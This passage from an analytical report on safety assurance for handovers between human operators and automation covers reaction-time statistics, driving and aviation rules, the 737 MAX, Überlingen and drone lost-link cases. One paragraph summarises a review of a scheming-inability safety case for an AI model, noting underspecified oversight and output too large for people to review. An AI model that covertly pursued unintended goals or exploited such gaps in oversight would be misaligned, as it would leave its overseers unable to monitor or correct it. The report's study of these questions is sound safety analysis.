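P(*R* > *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/4) / 0.6),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10 seconds, ln(10/4) / 0.6 is 1.53, and about 6% of responses are late. If the software detected the problem 10 seconds earlier, the operator would have 20 seconds, and about 0.4% would be late.

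A stricter target requires much more time:

| Tolerable share of late responses | Time the operator needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8.6 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 16 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 seconds |

Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the results. If another task raises the median response time to 6 seconds, about 20% of responses take longer than 10 seconds and 2% take longer than 20. If the median stays at 4 seconds but the log standard deviation rises to 0.8, the figures are 13% and 2%. The distribution also assumes that somebody always responds eventually. If the desk is empty 1% of the time, at least 1% of takeovers will fail however early the alarm sounds.

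Small trials provide little evidence about the slowest responses. If 50 independent trials produce no response slower than 20 seconds, the assurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of responses would be slower. It would take about 750 trials without a late response to show directly that the share is below 0.4%. With fewer trials, the assurer has to rely on the fitted curve where there is least data to check it.

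### How long drivers take

Researchers have often used driving simulators to measure how long drivers take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to do this on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening. With no other task, the median time was about 4.5 seconds, but times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. When the drivers were reading, the median was about 6 seconds and the range about 3 to 21. A designer who allowed twice the median would have given some drivers too little time.

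Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Repeated trials therefore give operators practice that they may lack in service, where they may not hear an alarm for months. The assurer should report each operator's first takeover separately.

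A person who takes hold of the controls also needs time to control the vehicle well. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.2 kilometres in that time.

None of these measurements comes from military ground stations. Trained operators may respond faster than drivers, but those watching several aircraft may respond more slowly. The driving results are a good reason to measure the full spread of response times, but a safety case for an aircraft can't simply reuse the numbers. Civil aviation has its own assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

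### The rule for automated lane keeping

The most exact handover rule applies to cars. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which perform the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and the treaty records of the United Nations (2020) list 57 parties. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments in force from January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h, according to *UN R157* (2021) in GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of vehicle rules.

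When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take back control. As soon as the demand begins, UNECE requires the car to suspend any on-board display that the driver is using for something else, such as a film. The system keeps driving and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before beginning the manoeuvre.

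For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres. The system must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the event.

With this approach, the safety case doesn't have to prove the hardest part of the timing claim, that nearly all drivers respond within 10 seconds, because the car stops if the driver doesn't. With the illustrative response times above, the car would stop after about 6% of takeover demands.

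A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, so the manufacturer still has to show that stops are rare and safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues point out that automotive engineers judge whether such a risk is acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear it. The driver may also take over before being ready. A driver who takes control after 6 seconds ends the takeover demand, but their steering may take much longer to become steady.

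### The human role and the fallback state

SACE's argument for operation outside the design domain has three main claims: the system detects when it is leaving the domain, it has a strategy for staying sufficiently safe outside it, and it remains safe during every transition. The strategy may include a handover to an operator where possible, but SACE does not require one. In one example, an autonomous ship in a channel of varying width might keep control after the channel has become too narrow, or hand over in wide water when the crew isn't ready.

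Hawkins and colleagues require developers to look for unsafe transitions like these. However, their warnings about reaction time, monitoring, skill and unclear authority appear in a note, which SACE uses for clarification. A developer could arguably complete the mandatory steps without measuring any takeovers. An assessor would have good reason to reject the resulting safety case, since SACE treats a transfer to manual control as safe only if it succeeds within an appropriate time.

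The right fallback state depends on the circumstances. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise, and a satellite that loses contact can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. But landing may be the wrong response for a drone that the wind has carried out to sea. Sometimes nobody is available to take over, and continuing autonomously outside the design domain is the safest option. A lost radio link needs its own planned response, since no operator can then help.

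The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, puts more emphasis on what designers can fairly ask of people. In its objectives for autonomous systems, SCSC-153B, SCSC (2022) requires safety-related demands on people to be "reasonable" and holds that unreasonable demands cannot make a system safe. A task for any member of the public should be less demanding than one for selected and trained staff. Data on human reliability, timeliness and attentiveness can help determine what is reasonable. Based on the illustrative response times, for instance, it would be unreasonable to give an operator 10 seconds to respond and expect only one late response in 1,000.

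SCSC also sets objectives for interfaces and training. Frequent software updates can gradually make an operator's training obsolete, and SCSC warns that organisations may be tempted to retrain too seldom to save money. If a system strays outside its intended domain, it should reach a safe state or try to return. If it strays routinely, the developers may need to change the requirements, their assumptions or the operators' training. In 2022, SCSC did not yet consider its objectives "proven through use". It issued a later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in 2024.

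UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers products that operate without human intervention. A developer who follows it cannot rely on an attentive driver in the safety case and has to show that the product can reach a safe condition by itself. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents the standard as a supplement to older road-vehicle standards, which cover failures and functional deficiencies but are not enough for higher levels of automation. Loba and colleagues observe that UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case but no process for building the argument.

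### Does a fallback state remove the dependence on people?

A safety case can rely on human oversight without adequately specifying it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google DeepMind argument that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument relied partly on an analogy with the oversight of human employees. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not adequately specified what the oversight consisted of in practice. They also noted that an AI system may produce more output than people can realistically review.

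Habli, Preston and Sujan (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, similarly criticise safety assurance for often focusing on technical criteria such as overall performance. In a safety case for the strike aircraft, the sentence "the operator monitors the aircraft and intervenes when necessary" would have the same weakness, because it gives no deadline, workload or required action, so no trial could refute it.

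One reply is that a fallback state makes these details less important. In the valley, the aircraft could start climbing by itself if no command had arrived 16 seconds after it lost the road. It would then have the 4 seconds it needs to clear the ridge, so a late or absent operator would no longer cause a crash.

The reply is convincing for late responses, but takeovers also fail in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft loses sight of the road 1,000 times. The software fails to detect the problem 10 times. In the other 990 cases, the operator is late 6% of the time, or about 59 times. Of the 931 responses that arrive in time, 2%, or about 19, are wrong. Without a fallback, 88 takeovers fail. A fallback that works for 99 in 100 late responses leaves about 30 failures, nearly all of them undetected problems or wrong responses.

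This fallback can't prevent most of those 30 crashes. If the software never detects the cloud, it triggers neither the alarm nor the climb. If the operator takes control in time but turns towards the hillside, the takeover cancels the automatic climb. To prevent these crashes, the developers could add a separate terrain warning that doesn't depend on the camera, but they would then have to decide whether it may act against the operator's command.

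## How does civil aviation certify the split between pilot and machine?

When civil aviation authorities certify an aircraft, they settle many questions about whether the pilot or the machine can overrule the other. For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have closely matched rules. The manufacturer rates each possible failure by the harm it would do, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Pilots can often keep a failure from becoming an accident, so the rating depends partly on what the manufacturer assumes they will do.

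### Severity against probability

The main rule is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations, and EASA's counterpart has the same number. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one accepted way to comply.

| Severity | Effect on the aeroplane and its occupants | Effect on the crew | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
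| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work, or less efficient work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much work or distress to be relied on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion |

The probabilities are averages over the life of every aeroplane of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 3 million hours a year in total. At the maximum permitted probabilities, it would have a given major failure 30 times a year and a given catastrophic one about once in 333 years. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

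### Where the pilot lowers the rating

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aeroplane stopped or malfunctioned. The FAA lets them count the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as an "alleviating factor". A failure that would destroy the aeroplane if the pilots ignored it can then be rated "major", because the pilots are expected to deal with it.

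The FAA says that crew action should not replace proper system design, and that engineers should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Where compliance depends on the crew, the manufacturer should verify that the aeroplane gives the indication, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists review these points, and in complex situations the manufacturer may have to confirm them in a simulator or in flight.

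The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. Instead, a safety analysis may assume that pilots take the corrective action if they can recognise the indications and the workload is not excessive. The civil method includes this assumed response in the severity rating, where a later reader can easily miss it. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E uses a separate software control category to record the operator's ability to intervene.

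Suppose a faulty sensor causes a control function to push the nose down once in a million flight hours. The engineers expect every crew to correct it, so they classify the failure as major. Its rate is then a tenth of the limit for major failures. But if one crew in 100 fails to recover, the fault causes a crash once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The design would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

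The limits on how often major and catastrophic failures may occur differ by a factor of 10,000. If a failure occurs as often as the major limit allows, and kills everyone on board whenever the crew mishandles it, the crew can mishandle it at most once in 10,000 times without the crash rate exceeding the catastrophic limit. That error rate is 100 times lower than the lowest that EEMUA 191 advises industrial plants to claim for their operators. An aircraft manufacturer may be relying on crews to achieve it without documenting that assumption.

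The FAA's position can be reasonably defended, because airline pilots train for specific emergencies and an invented error rate might be worse than an expert's yes or no, since engineers could adjust it until the total met the target. But response times are easier to measure than error rates. A manufacturer can report how long the slowest crews took in a simulator without guessing how often crews will fail.

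### Usable equipment and development effort

Section 25.1302 covers the equipment the crew uses. The FAA adopted it in 2013, after EASA had introduced its own version. It requires manufacturers to give trained pilots the controls and information they need for their tasks, in a form they can use at the speed the task demands. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to the flight. Pilots must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.

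The rule requires, as far as practicable, a means for the crew to manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. It does not require equipment that prevents every mistake. For example, if a pilot types the wrong altitude into the autopilot, the display could show the new altitude before the aeroplane climbs, so that the pilot could cancel it. Showing compliance usually involves pilots using the equipment, so the result depends on which pilots take part and which situations they face.

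The severity of a failure also determines how carefully engineers must develop a system. The engineering society SAE International published ARP4754B, a guide to developing aircraft and their systems, in 2023. The guide assigns each function a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. For software, DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome, while at level C they only have to execute every statement in the code.

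A major failure normally leads to level C. A generous assumption about pilots can therefore reduce both the reliability a function needs and the testing its software receives. This does not always happen, because a function may share a computer with more critical ones, and engineers can change the level of individual parts by adding independent protection. More testing would also do little to correct a wrong assumption about pilots, because software can meet all its requirements and still move the aeroplane when a sensor gives a false reading.

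### The 737 MAX as a test of the pilot assumption

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Too high an angle causes a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of two sensors could activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

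Boeing classified the hazard of unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and immediately trim away the extra force on the control column. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes cutting electrical power to the stabiliser trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them across all its models.

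ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that pilots were assumed to need one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The Indonesian investigators' finding, as quoted by AirInsight, gives three seconds for a correct response. The figures are compatible if the three seconds begin after recognition.

Boeing had pilots respond to the stabiliser movement in an engineering simulator, where they felt the column forces and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the tests left out the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In a real aeroplane, the same fault would also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the column, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing therefore tested only whether pilots could handle an isolated trim problem, which is easier than finding one among several false warnings.

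Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be too short. The Democratic majority of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) investigated the aircraft and found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test to 2012 and says Boeing recorded the outcome in six internal reports. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and the FAA did not require it to.

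On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault in service. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After several inputs, the captain cut the power to the trim. When he restored it, the problem returned, so he cut it again, and the crew finished the flight using the manual trim wheel. It had taken them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS, according to ThePrint.

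The next day, the same aeroplane took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS acted more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The pilots countered each input, though not fully at the end, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* says that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond. The first input lasted 10 seconds, so a response at three seconds would have stopped most of the movement, but by eight seconds most of it was over. The Indonesian investigators considered the delay understandable, because the pilots reacted to the growing force on the column by pulling against it before they used the trim switches.

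Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then, the FAA had issued an emergency directive describing the fault and telling pilots to cut the trim power and leave it off. The crew discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS input, and the flight data are consistent with the crew using them. But the aeroplane was still trimmed nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, they made two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

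The Ethiopian case is particularly strong evidence against taking the crew's response for granted, because the crew seems to have found the right procedure and still lost the aeroplane. A correct action taken late can leave pilots with a harder task than the one the engineers analysed. Two of the three flights with the fault ended in a crash. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but these outcomes are hard to reconcile with the assumption.

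Some of the blame plausibly lies elsewhere. NDTV reports that Lion Air should have grounded the aeroplane after faults on earlier flights, and the NTSB said it did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations. Still, an aeroplane sold worldwide has to be safe with the crews and airlines that will fly it. Pilots also had less guidance than Boeing's assumptions implied. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that, according to the Indonesian investigators, the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for pilots to respond properly.

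### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then every other manufacturer of large aeroplanes certified in the United States, to reassess any analysis that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to uncommanded control movements. The manufacturers were to consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem.

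The other four recommendations concerned methods and displays. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots and then write those tools into its rules and guidance. It also asked the FAA to set design standards for systems that help pilots find the most urgent action among many alerts, and then to require their installation. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already found that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

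Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. The FAA approved its return in November 2020, with changes to the design and pilot training. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. These changes make the aeroplane's safety depend less on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly.

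Congress then required manufacturers seeking a certificate for a new airliner to show that they used realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on test data or other technical validation and on the consensus of human factors experts. This requirement, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, takes effect only after the FAA has issued related regulations. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the agency aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

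A separate provision requires new aircraft types to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise their actions, but it exempts applications made before 27 December 2020. Congress set a separate timetable for the 737 MAX. Newly built MAX aeroplanes must have approved safety enhancements one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and every MAX in operation must have them two years later.

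The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote section 25.1309. Most of the new rule deals with latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and none from the 737 MAX report. The accompanying circular deals more with pilots. Congress had told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA now tells engineers in the circular that the number of simultaneous failures may affect how well a crew performs.

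The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* says the agency has expanded its own evaluation of manufacturers' assumptions about people. The agency also now requires the boards that assess training for a new aircraft to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists methods published by an industry group for predicting crew errors and for choosing representative pilots. A wider range of pilots should reveal more slow responses than a few test pilots would, provided the pilots don't know which failure is coming.

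### TCAS and the duty to obey a machine

Pilots must obey the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), whereas the 737 MAX crews had to overrule a machine. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If it predicts a collision, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilot usually flies the manoeuvre, though some Airbus aircraft can follow TCAS advisories on autopilot. In automatic ground collision avoidance, software flies the recovery.

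TCAS includes an explicit model of the pilot. It assumes that the pilot starts to respond to an instruction within 5 seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the instruction, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before the closest approach. A pilot who responds after 5 seconds gains about 460 feet by that point, while one who responds after 10 seconds gains about 340 feet. The delay reduces the separation, but TCAS can detect this and strengthen its advisory. It therefore tolerates a wrong assumption about the pilot's response better than MCAS did, as long as the pilot does eventually follow the instruction.

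On the night of 1 July 2002, a pilot did the opposite when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that would have warned him of the conflict. He noticed it late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend.

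Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed the way aviation authorities had introduced TCAS. International rules, national rules and operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradicted one another, so pilots had no consistent guidance on whom to obey. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization explicitly required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.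 A later version of TCAS was also better at reversing an advisory when the other aircraft does not follow its own.

The collision shows assurers why a function allocation has to include people outside the aircraft. Each TCAS unit gave a sound instruction, so testing the units alone would have revealed no fault. The missing safeguard was a common rule about which instruction had priority, known to pilots and controllers on both sides before the emergency.

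US legislators have since proposed replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa, whose designers used computers to optimise its advisories instead of writing all the decision rules by hand. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613 Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require the upgrade on aircraft that must already carry TCAS. In *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*, the trade association AEA expected that Congress would have to reconcile the bill with a competing Senate bill.

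### EASA's levels for machine learning

TCAS has a fixed task and a fixed rule about who must follow its instructions. Machine learning could take on a wider range of tasks, some of which pilots and controllers now share. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA divided AI systems into six levels by how much the software decides and does on its own. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a hypothetical assistant that helps an airliner divert to another airport.

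| Level | What the software does | The person's authority | Diversion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers and analyses information | Full | Shows the weather and runway length at each airport |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice of a decision or action | Full | Ranks the airports |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions that the person directs | Full | Flies to the airport the pilot selects |
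| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, towards a shared goal | Partial | Starts the diversion and agrees with the pilot who does what |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person stepping in when alerted | Limited | Diverts alone and alerts a supervisor if it has a problem |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no one supervising | None | Diverts with nobody able to take over |

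Levels 1A and 1B are decision support. The assurer has to show that the information is sound and, at 1B, that pilots will question a poor ranking. At 2A, the pilot still makes the decision, as in an approval step, but the software also carries out the action, so the pilot needs feedback to check that the software is doing what was asked.

The change from 2A to 2B is greater than it looks from the labels. At 2B, the software can make a decision before the pilot has considered it, and tasks can move between the pilot and the software during the flight. Both need up-to-date information about the situation and about who is doing what. A trial at 2A could test whether the software flies to the selected airport, while a trial at 2B would also have to test whether the pilot notices that the software has chosen the wrong one.

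At Level 3A, the supervisor no longer watches continuously, so the safety case must include every takeover claim, from detecting the problem to acting in time. At Level 3B, there is no supervisor, and all the evidence must come from the software, its safeguards and its fallback state.

These levels work differently from the American military control categories. EASA's concept paper sets the developer's objectives according to both the AI level and the criticality of the function. Human involvement adds objectives for explanations, displays and teamwork rather than simply reducing the amount of software analysis, so a manufacturer has less reason to add a nominal pilot role to the design.

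### What Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 would require

EASA published the first regulatory proposal based on this work on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes its purpose as preparing for requirements on AI-based assistance (level 1) and human-AI teaming (level 2). The proposal leaves advanced automation (level 3) for later.

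EASA wrote the specifications in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, records, accuracy and human oversight. Under the Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act applies to many industries, so EASA has to turn these general provisions into specific requirements that an aircraft manufacturer can show it meets.

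In the concept paper, such a demonstration starts with the developer describing the tasks, the users, the AI level and the operational design domain. The developer then has to justify the data used for the trained model, control the training process, and show that the model performs well on inputs that were not used in training. EASA calls this learning assurance. The developer also has to give users explanations they can use in the time available, and design for errors in the interaction between person and machine.

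Slides on EASA's proposal mark objectives as applying from level 1 or from level 2 upwards. They also show that EASA moved over-reliance on AI from its ethics objectives to human factors. This makes sense because human factors specialists can measure over-reliance in trials with planted errors, whereas ethics reviewers might accept a written assurance.

The proposal does not by itself oblige anyone to do this. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the framework to different fields of aviation. Until EASA completes that step, the specifications are a general framework with no binding requirements for a particular aircraft.

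Manufacturers also need an industry standard for the engineering work, because DO-178C suits machine learning poorly. As with the military standard's code checks, a developer can complete the required tests of a neural network's code and learn almost nothing about which inputs the network will get wrong. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing such a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a machine learning development process between the existing system and software processes. It was still a draft in 2025.

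The first version of the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, from 2024, sets out the agency's position but contains no certification requirements. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and separates "learned" systems, whose models stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. An authority can test and approve a fixed model, but the evidence for a changing one can go out of date after certification.

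The FAA also wants developers to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. This conflicts with EASA's language of teaming and collaboration. EASA's terms reflect a real design problem, since software that reassigns tasks in flight needs a different interface from a passive display. But calling software a teammate may lead designers to assume it will notice when something is wrong, as a second pilot would. Whatever the software is called, an assurer should ask for evidence for each task it performs.

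### Can one pilot do the work of two?

Two pilots are normally at the controls of an airliner, sharing the work and checking each other. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a consortium led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpit designs, extended minimum-crew operations could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. The main problems included pilot incapacitation, loss of cross-checking, fatigue and boredom. A lone pilot also has to leave the controls to use the toilet, and a resting pilot who wakes to an emergency may be groggy for some time.

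The study's conclusion covers only what anyone can show with existing cockpits, so it leaves open whether one pilot could ever be safe enough. EASA is now looking at "smart cockpit" technology, which might help two-pilot crews first. New equipment could detect incapacitation or flag a wrong entry, but it would need its own evidence, including proof that it would catch the errors a second pilot now catches.

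The result also bears on the crew actions that engineers treat as accomplished under section 25.1309. With two pilots, one can fly while the other reads the checklist, and either can notice that the other has misunderstood an alert. If one is asleep, the other has to do both jobs alone when an alert comes. A manufacturer could therefore have to reassess every rating that relied on the crew, even if the failure rates, software and displays were unchanged.

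## What happens when the link fails, or the machine takes control from the pilot?

Unlike a lone airline pilot, the pilot of an uncrewed aircraft needs a data link to see the instruments and move the controls. If the link fails, the aircraft has to continue with nobody in control. In some combat aircraft, software takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. In both cases, people have to decide beforehand what the machine will do, because nobody can approve its actions at the time.

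### Flying without a link

NATO's *STANAG 4671* is an airworthiness code for fixed-wing military uncrewed aircraft weighing 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. It adapts European rules for light aeroplanes and draws on an earlier UK Ministry of Defence design standard.

Under the first edition, no single failure in the control link may lead to a hazardous event. The ground station must warn the crew when they are likely to lose the link, for instance because the aircraft is about to bank and its body will block the antenna. If the link fails completely, the station must alert the crew by sight and sound, and the aircraft must try to reconnect by itself. Under NATO's guidance, the aircraft should also store its lost-link route, and the station should predict and display the aircraft's position.

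The aircraft also needs an emergency recovery capability that either ends the flight immediately or follows a procedure that limits the danger to people on the ground, such as flying to a site where a crash is unlikely to kill anyone. NATO does not accept blowing up the aircraft in the air as a way to comply.

Designers must decide how long the aircraft waits before it starts this programmed behaviour. ASTM (2022), an international standards body, uses the term "link timeout" in its standard for small drones for the delay after the system has confirmed the loss. The aircraft will abandon its task at every brief interruption if the timeout is too short, and may meet a hazard before it responds if the timeout is too long. The strike aircraft in the valley was 20 seconds from the ridge and needed 4 seconds to climb. If it lost its link at the same moment as its view of the road, it would have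 16 seconds to confirm the loss and complete the timeout.

NATO gives one designated operator overall responsibility for the aircraft's safety, much like an airliner's captain. That operator remains responsible during a lost link but cannot influence the flight. The important decisions are the route, altitude and timeout, which people have already chosen, so an assurer should examine how they chose them.

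The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) sets out American good practice for uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air. Programmes may depart from a precept if they document their reasons. If the link fails, the system should enter a predetermined state of acceptable risk while it tries to reconnect. The choice of fallback state matters for any kind of failure. In one of the guide's examples, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset "safe" state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

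When the link fails, an armed aircraft may later act on an outdated command. Suppose the operator orders a strike on a lorry and the link drops before the message arrives. If the system delivers the message two minutes later, a bus may be where the lorry was. The Department of Defense suggests limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid. *Certified Category UAS*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), asks designers to consider making weapons enter a predetermined safe state whenever the link fails.

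Civil rules put more weight on making the aircraft predictable to air traffic controllers. The US standards body RTCA has published DO-400, a set of procedures for civil aircraft that lose their link. The procedures become official guidance only after the FAA formally considers them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. Britain's civil regulator, the CAA, was still seeking comments on early proposals for control links when it published *CAP3154* (2025). The UK Military Aviation Authority sorts remotely piloted aircraft into open, specific and certified categories according to risk, so the evidence it expects depends largely on whom a failure could hurt.

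### The Predator crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B over southern Arizona at night. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Either console could control the aircraft, so the same lever had two functions.

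| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

When the first console froze, the pilot switched control to the second, where the camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. Pilots were supposed to match the levers on both consoles before switching, but this pilot did not consult the checklist. The lever's middle position triggered the aircraft's fuel valve to close, and the engine stopped.

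The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why. The camera console's main display did not show engine data, another screen mixed the engine warning with several others, and every fault set off the same tone. The second console was working, but the pilot could not tell whether it had frozen too. The NTSB found that a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine.

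Instead, the pilot sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route. By then the aircraft was running on battery power and had shut down its satellite link and the transponder that showed controllers its position. It followed the route but kept losing altitude until the ground station's radio could no longer reach it. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

If the link never returned, the lost-link procedure would keep even an aircraft with a working engine circling until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The planners had no standard method for keeping that route away from people and buildings. The NTSB recommended routes that could end in a safe crash zone, and a way to restart the engine that did not need a direct radio path.

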